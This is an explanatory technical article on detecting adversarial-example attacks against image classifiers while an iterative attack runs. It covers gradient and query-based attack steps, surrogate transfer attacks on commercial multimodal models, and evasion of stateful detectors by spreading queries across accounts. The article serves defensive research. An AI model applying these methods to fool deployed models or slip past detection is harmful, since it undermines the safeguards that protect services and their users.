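# Detecting adversarial examples while the attack is still running

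## How an iterative attack unfolds and what a defender can see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an image network that correctly recognises a tiger cat in a photograph, but labels it a bus after a small, specific change to the pixel values. The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and researchers have since found them for malware detectors, speech recognition and face recognition.

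Most attack algorithms search for an adversarial example by changing an input slightly, checking the effect and repeating, sometimes thousands of times. Each unfinished version is a candidate. An attack run consists of these candidates and all the other test inputs used to produce one adversarial example. A defender who could recognise the candidates could stop the run before it produced anything harmful. The opportunity to do so depends on the path the search takes and on whether the defender can observe any of it.

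### The perturbation budget

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines x + δ as an adversarial example if c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, δ is the change and c(x) is the label that the model gives to x. The definition also requires that the model classify x correctly.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. It is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still see the same picture. The double bars denote a measure of size, most often the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). A common budget for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is 4/255, which means that no pixel value changes by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The main alternative is the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm), which lets a few pixels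 change a lot if the rest stay the same. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a specific wrong label that the attacker picks in advance.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which way to move. This is the white-box setting, and its standard algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its kind. One step turns candidate x_t into the next:

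$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient, ∇L, gives how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value went up. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. The algorithm increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

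An attack on a linear classifier is a simple example of an iterative run. Suppose the images have 3,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the model adds them up with weights that are all either +0.05 or −0.05. A positive total means the correct class, and the original image scores 1.0. The gradient of the score is the same for every image because it consists of the weights, so each PGD step moves every pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. With a step size of 0.002, the score falls by 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.3 per step. If the perturbation budget is 0.02 per pixel, the attack reaches it after ten steps.

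| Step | Score of the correct class | Model's answer | Change to each pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | right | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.4 | right | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.1 | right | 0.006 |
| 4 | −0.2 | wrong | 0.008 |
| 7 | −1.1 | wrong | 0.014 |
| 10 | −2.0 | wrong | 0.020 |

The label flips at step 4. This is first success, the first step at which a candidate both fools the model and stays within the budget. Although the attacker now has a working adversarial example, the run continues for six more steps and reaches a score of −2.0 at step 10. The attack has then converged, because the budget is used up and the projection undoes any further step. An alarm at step 6 would be two steps too late, even though it would come four steps before the end of the run.

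The two events need not both happen. With a budget of 0.006, the same run would converge without succeeding, and its score would stay at 0.1 from step 3 onwards.

In a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, but the attack progresses similarly. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random starting points around the same image and found that the loss rose fairly steadily, then levelled off after a small number of steps. The first wrong answer tends to come even sooner. On an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool the model. The usual recommendation is to run 1,000 or more. Three popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) complete every step because they do not check during the run whether the model has given a wrong answer.

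Some of that excess is habit, but an attacker who intends to use a candidate elsewhere also has reason to push deeper, because one that has only just crossed the boundary may fail on a slightly different model. The small number of steps before success makes detection harder. If three steps suffice, and each can use up a quarter of the budget, a defender has only two earlier candidates to catch, and the second may already carry half of the permitted change. Halving the step size would roughly double the number of early candidates with little effect on the attack's strength. Lead measured in PGD steps therefore means little without the step size.

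### Searching without the gradient

Most commercial models let users see only their outputs. An attacker in this black-box setting can't compute the model's gradient directly, but can estimate it by querying the model. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the model returns its confidence in each label, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the label.

The obvious method is to nudge one pixel at a time and watch the score. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels this takes 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, point out. Their own attack, known as NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from, nudges all the pixels at once in random directions. It draws random noise patterns u₁, …, u_m and queries the model on both sides of the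 current candidate, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments). The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where P is the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants. If confidence is higher on the plus side, the estimate leans towards u; if on the minus side, away from it. On the linear classifier above, the scores of the two probes differ by exactly 2σ times the product of the weights and u, so each pair measures how well one random direction agrees with the weights, and the average over many pairs approximates the weights themselves. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the estimate in place of the gradient.

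Ilyas and colleagues used 50 probes to estimate the gradient at each step. Their targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded 99.2% of the time. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps, and nearly all of the queries were probes.

HopSkipJump, or HSJA, manages with labels alone. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, exploit the fact that a bare label is informative when the input lies right on the boundary between two labels, because there a tiny nudge can change the answer. Each round has a fixed order:

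1. A binary search between the current candidate and the original image finds a point almost exactly on the boundary.
2. The attacker sends random probes around that point, 100 in the first round and 100√t in round t. Each probe counts as +1 if the model still gives a label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. The average of the random directions, weighted by these signs, approximates the direction of the gradient.
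3. The attacker steps in that direction, halving the step until the result still has the wanted label, and starts again.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that 96.06% of queries go to estimating gradients and 3.93% to the binary search and similar line searches. It also notes that the candidate image does not move until an estimate is complete. By the fourth round, the defender therefore receives 200 queries scattered closely around one image before the candidate moves again. The queries have to be close because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood. Detectors that look for similar queries exploit this crowding.

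A black-box run gives a defender far more chances to raise an alarm than a three-step PGD run, but still not much time. According to the HopSkipJump paper, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, a run of 11,550 queries takes about six and a half minutes, so any useful response has to be automatic.

### Two places to start

PGD and the score-based version of NES both start at the original image and move away until the label changes. The NES candidates are within the perturbation budget from the start, so the attack only has to change the label.

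Decision-based attacks mostly work in the other direction, starting from an input that already gets a label the attacker wants and moving back towards the original. They do this because the label alone doesn't show any progress while the model keeps answering correctly. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random pixels if any wrong label will do, or from any picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then repeatedly proposes a small random move that also brings the image closer to the original, and keeps the move only if the image still gets a desired label. It adjusts the size of its moves so that about half of the sideways ones, which stay at roughly the same distance from the original, meet that condition. HopSkipJump starts from the original blended with just enough noise to fool the model, or from a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted.

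*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as successful when the model gives the target label to the candidate and the candidate lies within ε of the original. This definition covers attacks in both directions. Some start at the original and stay within ε of it while searching for a candidate that gets the target label. Others start with an input that already gets the target label and move it towards the original until it is within ε.

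An early candidate in an iterative attack can be an unaltered image that the model labels correctly. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, they wanted a picture of skiers that it would label "dog", and they started from a photograph of a dog. A detector that looks for signs of tampering would find none in that photograph. Over many queries, they changed the picture until it showed skiers, while the service kept labeling it "dog".

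It also means that the point at which such an attack first succeeds depends on the choice of ε. In the HopSkipJump experiments with targeted attacks on ImageNet, the median ℓ2 distance from the original was 72 after 1,000 queries, 39 after 5,000 and 11 after 20,000. If spread evenly over the image, those distances would change each pixel value by about 47, 25 and 7 on the 255-point scale. With a strict ε, the first success comes after more than 20,000 queries. On the small images of CIFAR-10, where any wrong label counted, about 70% of runs were within 8/255 of the original after only 1,000 queries. The same detector, firing at query 500, would therefore have a comfortable margin in the ImageNet setting but a thin one in the CIFAR-10 setting.

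### Whether the candidates arrive at all

Defenders can detect an attack in progress only if they receive the candidate inputs, whatever signal they use. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run PGD on a private computer and send the defended system a single query containing the finished input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), whose detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* watches sequences of queries, say that such a defence is not feasible against white-box attacks because the defender cannot see the attacker's offline computation.

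An attacker can succeed even when the target model's weights are secret, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another trained for the same task. The attacker can therefore search on a substitute (or "surrogate") model and send only the result to the target. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to the surrogate and makes no queries to the target during the search.

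Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a current example in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They target closed commercial systems that accept both pictures and text, naming GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as examples. The attacker takes a source picture and a target picture and adjusts the source, within a set limit, until several openly available image encoders represent it much as they represent the target. These encoders turn a picture into numbers that a language model can use. The companies that run the commercial systems receive none of the intermediate pictures.

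Older work treated transfer as the weaker threat. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred, and Li and colleagues leave transfer to other defences, chiefly training on adversarial examples from several models. Those judgements date from 2018 and 2020 and concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so they offer little reassurance to a company that runs a multimodal model in 2026.

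Some attacks fall between pure transfer and iterative querying. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) counts the queries an attacker sends to the victim while building the attack, and separates pure transfer from a variant that uses a small, bounded number of them. The attacker uses these queries to learn something about how the victim interprets the image, while surrogates still supply every update to the image. The defender sees only a handful of queries, rather than the hundreds of near-copies that HopSkipJump sends. An attacker may also train a surrogate on the victim's outputs. This can take a great many queries, but they serve as training data and need not resemble the eventual adversarial example.

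Even when candidates arrive, they may not arrive together. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) assumes an attacker who hides attack queries among ordinary ones and spreads them over several accounts.

A researcher can save every candidate from a PGD run and show them to a detector one by one, which is a fair way to find out at what stage a signal appears. But the detector could serve as an alarm during a real attack only if the attacker had to submit those same candidates.

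### Detectors and how to score them

A stateless detector checks each input alone, for example by looking for statistical traces of tampering in the image or unusual activity inside the model. A stateful detector records earlier inputs and compares each new one with them. Park and colleagues call most defences "post-mortem", because those defences assume that the adversarial example already exists, and contrast them with detection "in the making". When a finished adversarial example arrives by itself, the attacker's search is already over, and only a stateless detector has any chance of catching it.

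The detection rate is the share of attack queries or attack runs that a detector flags, and it is meaningful only if the unit is stated. If a detector flags 50 of the 5,000 queries in a single attack run, its detection rate is 1% by query and 100% by run. Li and colleagues report both rates, and they count a run as detected only if a flag comes before the attack succeeds. The query rate matters too, because an attacker who loses one account can continue from another without losing progress.

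The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs, meaning those from ordinary users, that the detector wrongly flags. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set theirs at 0.1%, measured by streaming the images of a training set in random order, and acknowledge that a lower rate may be needed in practice. Random order makes a detector that looks for similar inputs seem better than it is. Lee and colleagues point out that successive stills from a surveillance camera are benign but almost identical. Lee and colleagues also compute their false positive rates over sequences of queries, so those rates can't be compared directly with the 0.1%.

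Neither rate measures when the alarm came. Lead time does, by counting the steps or queries from the first alarm to the first success. In the linear example, an alarm at step 2 has a lead time of two steps, and an alarm at step 7 has a lead time of minus three. Lead time is undefined for runs that never succeed, so an evaluator must report them separately. Otherwise, a detector tested on a robust model, where most attacks fail anyway, gets credit for warning of attacks that never succeed.

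## Why detectors that judge one input tend to fire late

A stateless detector would be more useful if it could recognise unfinished candidates as well as finished adversarial examples. Researchers who varied attack strength found that several stateless detectors respond weakly or not at all to attacks already strong enough to defeat the model. Most of this evidence comes from white-box attacks researchers ran on their own computers, so it shows at what stage a signal appears but not whether a defender would receive it.

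### A small signal among ordinary variation

When an attack starts at the original image, there is nothing to detect at first. After one step of PGD, each pixel has changed by at most the step size, often 1/255 or 2/255, and JPEG compression can easily change pixels by more than that.

Many detectors therefore examine the activity inside the network. Each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, and these effects multiply, so a small difference can become large deep inside the network. If ten layers each enlarged a difference by a factor of 1.5, it would end up almost 58 times as large. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) attached autoencoders to several hidden layers of an image classifier. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. These were trained only on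 ordinary data, so they rebuilt unusual activity badly, and the size of the error measured how far the activity was from normal.

A network's layers can amplify only the perturbation the attacker has added so far. While the perturbation is small, halving it roughly halves the internal shift. Wójcik and colleagues increased the perturbation of single images from zero to twice the usual budget and plotted the network's internal activity. The activity started in the range of normal images and gradually moved away from it. Under PGD and other strong attacks, it also stayed in the normal range for several layers, and the final layers separated attacked images from normal ones best.

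A detector that judges one input is unlikely to flag a gradual shift until the shift is large relative to the differences among benign inputs. Suppose benign inputs' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The defender sets the alarm at 2.33, so that 1% of benign inputs trigger it, and each step of an attack adds 0.5 to the score. Across many runs like the linear one above, which first succeeds at step 4 and ends at step 10, the detector flags 9% of the candidates at step 2, 20% at step 3, 37% at step 4, 88% at step 7 and over 99% at step 10. Since the score only rises within a run, these are also the shares of runs with an alarm by that step. Only one run in five therefore triggers an alarm before the attack first succeeds.

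The usual training data make this worse. Wójcik and colleagues, for example, trained and tested the supervised version of their detector on adversarial examples that already fooled the model. A detector that learns to separate originals from finished examples can put its dividing line anywhere between them, and early candidates may well fall on the benign side. Training on unfinished candidates would move the line closer to the originals, but it would also cause some more false alarms.

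### Detection by perturbation size

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-like Adversarial Attacks*, measured how detection depends on the size of the perturbation. Their detector looks for local linearity. A network is locally linear around an input if its gradient points in nearly the same direction at all nearby points, as the gradient of a linear classifier does everywhere. Zhou and Patel conjectured that networks behave more linearly around the products of PGD-like attacks than around ordinary images. They tested each input by attacking it again:

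1. Starting from the input, the detector takes six steps of the basic iterative method, or BIM, which is PGD without a random start. The steps are 2/255 each and stay within 8/255 of the input. An attack needs a label to move away from, and the detector doesn't know the true one. It uses the label that the model considers least likely, because a strong attack tends to push the true label to the bottom.
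2. At the input and after each step, the detector computes the gradient of every output of the network, which gives seven sets of gradients.
3. For each output, it compares the seven gradients in pairs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. It keeps the 7-by-7 table of the output with the highest average.
4. It fits the curve A·exp(−|i − j|/σ) to that table, where i and j are the positions of the two gradients in the sequence. A larger σ means that the gradients stay similar over more steps. A support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, then sorts inputs by A and σ.

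If somebody has already attacked the input, the six steps continue that attack and the gradients agree from the start. On an ordinary image, the steps begin a new attack and the early gradients disagree. Zhou and Patel call this the "sequel attack effect".

They trained a separate classifier for each perturbation budget, using only 50 images and their BIM versions. The tests covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ResNet-18, and 512 ImageNet images with the much deeper ResNet-152. Every attack ran for 100 steps. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flagged, whether or not the model misclassified them.

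| Budget ε | ImageNet: model still right | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: false positives | CIFAR-10: model still right | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 20.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 91.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 1.1% |

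On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack made the model misclassify every image, and the detector flagged none of them. The detector became reliable only at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed a larger budget, but at 4/255 the model already misclassified more than 90% of images, and the detector again flagged none.

The zeros at 2/255 need careful reading because the detector flagged no benign images either. It had found no useful dividing line and passed every image. A setting that flagged images more readily might have caught a few attacks. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the detector flagged attacked images only slightly more often than benign ones, at 4.7% against 1.4%. More training data would probably not have helped much, since Zhou and Patel report only marginal gains beyond about 200 samples.

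Detection also depends on the architecture. On Swin, a transformer network for images, detection rates under the same attack were 4.1%, 13.7%, 77.3% and 97.9% at the four budgets. The attack became detectable at smaller budgets than on ResNet-152, but Swin's accuracy had already fallen to zero at 4/255.

This detector is a poor early alarm even where it works, for two further reasons. It needs the gradient of each of the 1,000 ImageNet outputs at seven points, or 7,000 backward passes through the network per image, while an attacker needs one per step. It also detects little besides attacks that follow the model's own gradient. The candidates a defender could observe are those of the score-based NES attack, but when Zhou and Patel tried that attack without giving the detector the budget, it flagged 3.1% of attacked inputs on ResNet-152, at a false positive rate of 1.6%.

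### Detection by number of steps

Zhou and Patel used 100 steps to produce their perturbations with a budget of 2/255, so these are not equivalent to early candidates in a run with a budget of 16/255, which have had only a few steps. Their appendix comes closer to showing how detection changes during a run. It reports separate BIM runs of different lengths on CIFAR-10, all with a false positive rate of 1.1%. It doesn't state ε, but the 100-step result matches the one for 16/255.

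| Steps in the run | Model still right | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| 25 | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 79.2% |

BIM has no random element, so if the step size was the same throughout, a five-step run produces the same candidates as the first five steps of a 100-step run, and the table can be read as the history of one long attack. By step 5, the model is wrong on more than 96% of images, but the detector has flagged only 7%. It takes about 15 steps to flag half of them. An attacker who stops at the first wrong answer saves computation and avoids most of the detection. Zhou and Patel warn that shorter attacks are more likely to get past their method.

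In one check, they used a binary search to pull finished examples back towards the original until they lay close to the decision boundary. On ImageNet with ResNet-152 and an initial budget of 16/255, the detector still flagged 90.6% of these examples. They do not report how small the perturbations had become. If the perturbations were small, the trace depends less on their length than on their direction, which a long attack has had many steps to refine. An early candidate would be hard to detect whether the trace depends mainly on length or on direction.

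Wójcik and colleagues found a similar effect with a different signal. They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set using PGD with different numbers of iterations, then ran the results through a version of their detector trained only on normal data. Detection improved with more iterations. They left a full explanation to future work.

They also noticed the same weakness in an older detector, which adds random noise to an input and checks how the model's outputs change. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the detector scored 96% against PGD with 100 iterations, 60% against BIM and 46% against the single-step fast gradient sign method. A designer who tested it only against the long PGD attack would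 have missed this weakness.

### How soon the attack succeeds

Late detection matters more because attacks on undefended models succeed early. On ImageNet, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps, after which no pixel had moved by more than 3/255. In Zhou and Patel's tests, 3/255 falls between the budget at which nothing was detected and the budget at which the detection rate was 4.7%. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of ResNet. Detection was about 20% at 8/255, but an attacker would need at least eight steps of 1/255 to get that far, and the attack Doldo and colleagues ran could not reach it within its budget of 4/255. Such an attack could run to convergence without triggering the alarm.

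In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) ran BIM for 30 iterations on three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). After each iteration they divided the model's error rate by its final error rate. On undefended classifiers this ratio levelled off after about five iterations. Liu and colleagues wanted to generate training data with less computation, and this result helped because many intermediate candidates were already strong adversarial examples. It also means that most candidates in a saved run come after the first success, so a detection rate averaged over all 30 would mainly measure alarms raised after the attack had succeeded.

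Some attacks take much longer than the median. Doldo and colleagues report that successful attacks often take fewer than ten iterations, but that some images take thousands before the model misclassifies them. Those runs leave plenty of time for a warning. They occur mostly on models trained to resist attack, where many other runs never succeed.

### Leaving small perturbations to adversarial training

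If small perturbations are the problem, the defender could make the model resist them and use the detector for large ones. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Zhou and Patel saw the appeal of this approach, since small perturbations are hard to detect but easy to defend against, while large ones are easy to detect but hard to defend against.

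Adversarial training makes the attack take more steps. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the error ratio rose more slowly on adversarially trained classifiers, reaching 0.8 to 0.9 of its final value at about iteration 10 on the two simpler datasets and iteration 7 on CIFAR-10. The steps cannot add up to the full budget before those iterations. A detector would have seven to ten candidates to examine, and the later ones would carry most of the permitted change.

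Adversarial training delays the attack, but Zhou and Patel found it ineffective in combination with their own detector on ImageNet. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained versions, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. On the trained versions, the gradients around benign images already agreed closely with one another. Their detector uses this agreement to identify attacks, so the measurements for benign and attacked images overlapped almost completely. Their explanation is that adversarial training makes the network very linear around ordinary data, and an attack can't make it much more linear.

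This objection applies to pairing adversarial training with a gradient-consistency detector, but it may not apply to detectors that use other signals. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) combined adversarial training with two detectors in *Attack as Defense*, one of them designed for large distortions. They report that attacks built to evade the defence succeeded 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 without the detectors and 0% with them. Their main detector measures how easily an input can be attacked, which depends on its distance from the decision boundary.

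### Signals that do not grow with the attack

A finished adversarial example that only just fools the model lies very close to the decision boundary, however small its perturbation. A detector that measures distance to the boundary can work best against the attacks that perturb the input least.

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, supply a mathematical argument for one such detector. It concerns the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label by minimising

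$$F(x) = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 + a \cdot \max\{Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x),\ 0\}$$

Here x₀ is the original image, t is the model's label for it, Z_i is the model's raw score for label i, and a is a weight. While the model still assigns label t, the second term pushes the candidate towards the boundary. Once the label changes, that term is zero and only the distance to x₀ is left to reduce, so the candidate moves back towards x₀ until it settles on the boundary.

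The detector runs the same attack a second time, starting from the input it has received. An ordinary image usually needs a sizeable change to switch labels, while an image that the first attack left at the boundary needs only a tiny one. Rottmann and colleagues prove that, as the number of iterations in the first attack grows, the length of the second perturbation comes to separate attacked and original images perfectly. The proof assumes that the first attack succeeded and stopped close to the point where it would converge, so it doesn't cover the candidates the attack produces on the way there.

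In practice, 1,000 iterations for each attack were enough for good separation, with an AUROC of 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. The second attack also returned 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to their original label.

The proof doesn't cover early candidates, and the geometry suggests they may be detectable. A PGD candidate approaches the boundary until it first fools the model, then moves away from it. In the linear run above, the original image is 0.0067 per pixel from the boundary. At step 3, one step before success, the candidate is only 0.0007 away. By step 10 the distance is 0.0133, twice that of the original. A detector that flagged short distances would fire just before success and stop firing later, the opposite of the pattern in Zhou and Patel's tables.

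A detector that flags inputs near the decision boundary gives less warning when many benign inputs also lie there. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 CIFAR-10 images with their attacked versions, using an estimate of the smallest perturbation that would change each label. The average was 0.385 for benign images, 0.274 after the fast gradient sign method, 0.033 after BIM and 0.0005 after Carlini-Wagner. A candidate halfway to the boundary would score about 0.19, still nearly six times the average for finished BIM examples. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging most benign images would probably miss it. Computing this estimate for one CIFAR-10 image took almost 20 minutes, so their detector instead counts the iterations that a fresh attack needs.

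*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* uses the same geometry without access to the model's weights. Its detector, Falcon, which Shen, Bi and colleagues presented in February 2026, adds noise to each input and checks whether the model's output changes. It puts the noise where it should least affect how the model recognizes an ordinary image. In one illustration, an adversarial picture of a football lost its label at a noise level of 0.10, while the clean original kept its label up to 2.40. On six commercial image services, Falcon detected about 80% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

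Boundary-based detectors could have their best chance of an early alarm against decision-based attacks. HopSkipJump moves its candidate image to the decision boundary in the first round, when the image is still far outside the perturbation budget and the first success may be thousands of queries away. This follows from how the attack works, and a designer would have to confirm it by replaying the early rounds of real runs.

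Some detectors look at the image alone. Zhou and Patel tested one that uses natural scene statistics, which are regularities in how the pixel values of ordinary photographs vary. They gave it the same small training set. Against BIM on ImageNet with ResNet-152, it detected 2.9%, 19.1%, 39.6% and 47.2% of attacked inputs at the four budgets, with false positive rates between 0.4% and 1.4%. At 4/255 it caught four times as many as the gradient method, but its detection rate then levelled off. Against a variant of BIM with momentum, detection fell from 41.4% at 8/255 to 9.1% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 it failed almost completely. Even its better result at small budgets doesn't provide early warning, because ResNet-152 already misclassified every attacked image at 2/255.

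### What newer detectors report

A high detection rate on finished adversarial examples does not measure when the detector would first have fired during the attack. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) focus on attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label from adversarial examples. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

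Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 successful targeted examples for each evaluation. The attacks that limit the largest pixel change used a single budget of 8/255 and were optimised against the detector for 80 iterations. At a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier caught 39% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and 47% on STL-10, another image dataset. Simpler detectors, each attacked directly, caught almost none. This is useful evidence about determined attackers, but the paper includes no results for weaker or unfinished attacks.

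The design also limits how early the verifier could fire. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the classifier still gives the correct label, and a verifier trained to recover that label should agree. Disagreement becomes likely only once the classifier is wrong. A targeted attack gives the verifier more opportunity to fire before the attack succeeds, because the classifier may assign a candidate other wrong labels before the one the attacker wants.

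Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, do test weak attacks, with budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255, but their detector judges a batch of inputs together. It measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch and how those features respond to added noise, then compares both measurements with those from a store of clean examples. A statistical test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, at a false alarm rate the defender sets in advance.

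The detector recognised attacked batches almost every time, even with ten inputs per batch and a budget of 4/255. A similar but older test, which compares the average features of the two groups, detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 inputs, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Pooling helps because random differences between individual inputs partly cancel, while a shift shared by the attacked inputs remains.

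The method has two drawbacks. A harmless change in what users send can trigger an alarm if it alters the same features, because the test detects any difference from the clean store. An alarm also covers the whole batch, so the defender still has to find out which of the ten inputs came from an attacker.

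## Detecting an attack from many similar queries

A group of queries can be suspicious even when each one looks ordinary by itself. A stateless detector would not flag a photograph of a dog, or a copy of it with every pixel value changed by less than one level. Together the two are suspicious, because ordinary users have little reason to submit the same picture again with invisible changes.

Li and colleagues compared consecutive queries from eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier with 2,000 random pairs of benign images. On average, the attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together in Euclidean distance.

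Similarity between queries can be detected from the start of an attack, because the first queries around an unaltered photograph are already near-copies of each other. If the attacker takes smaller steps, each query is harder to recognise as adversarial on its own but easier to match with the previous one.

An attacker could spread the queries further apart to avoid detection, but this would also weaken the attack. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) modelled each attack query as an image plus random noise and varied the amount of noise. With more noise, the detectors caught fewer queries at the same false positive rate, but the attacker's gradient estimates also got worse and raised the model's loss less.

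### The general procedure

Detectors that look for similar queries follow roughly the same procedure. When a query arrives, the system takes these steps:

1. It encodes the query as a short list of numbers or hashes.
2. It compares this encoding with the encodings of earlier queries.
3. It counts the features they share, or averages the distances between them.
4. It raises an alarm if the query is more similar to earlier ones than a threshold allows.
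5. It adds the encoding to the store. Some designs also empty the store after an alarm.

Hooda and colleagues note that the designs differ mainly in the encoding, which determines what changes count as small. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a slight rotation moves almost every pixel, making two copies of a picture look far apart. Comparing them is also slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one 224-by-224 image with a million stored images.

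### Distance to the nearest earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner encode each image with a neural network that they call a similarity encoder. They started from a small CIFAR-10 classifier, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and trained the result on pairs of images. A positive pair consists of an image and an altered copy of it, for example one that is rotated, brighter or noisier. A negative pair consists of two different images. The training minimises

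$$L = \lVert e_i - e_p \rVert^2 + \max\big(0,\ m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert^2\big)$$

where e_i and e_p are the encodings of a positive pair, and e_j and e_n those of a negative pair. The first term pulls altered copies together. The second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which the researchers set to √10.

The detector keeps a separate history for each account. For every new query, it finds the k = 50 closest earlier encodings in that history and averages their distances from the new query's encoding. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. It then empties the account's history, and the operator can ban the account. They suggest the operator might wait for a random number of further queries before banning the account, so that the attacker cannot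 tell which query set off the alarm.

The choice of k sets a minimum delay, because the detector has nothing to average until it has stored k queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with k = 3 and ten queries, a to j. The detector stores a, b and c, so it can raise its first alarm at d. If it does, it empties the history, stores e, f and g, and can next raise an alarm at h, so ten queries can produce at most two alarms. In general, Q queries can produce at most Q/(k + 1) alarms, rounded down. With k = 50, the earliest alarm comes at query 51.

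In tests by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the detector raised one alarm per 51 queries against each of two attacks, which is about as often as this limit allows. The Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms, and the label-only version of NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms.

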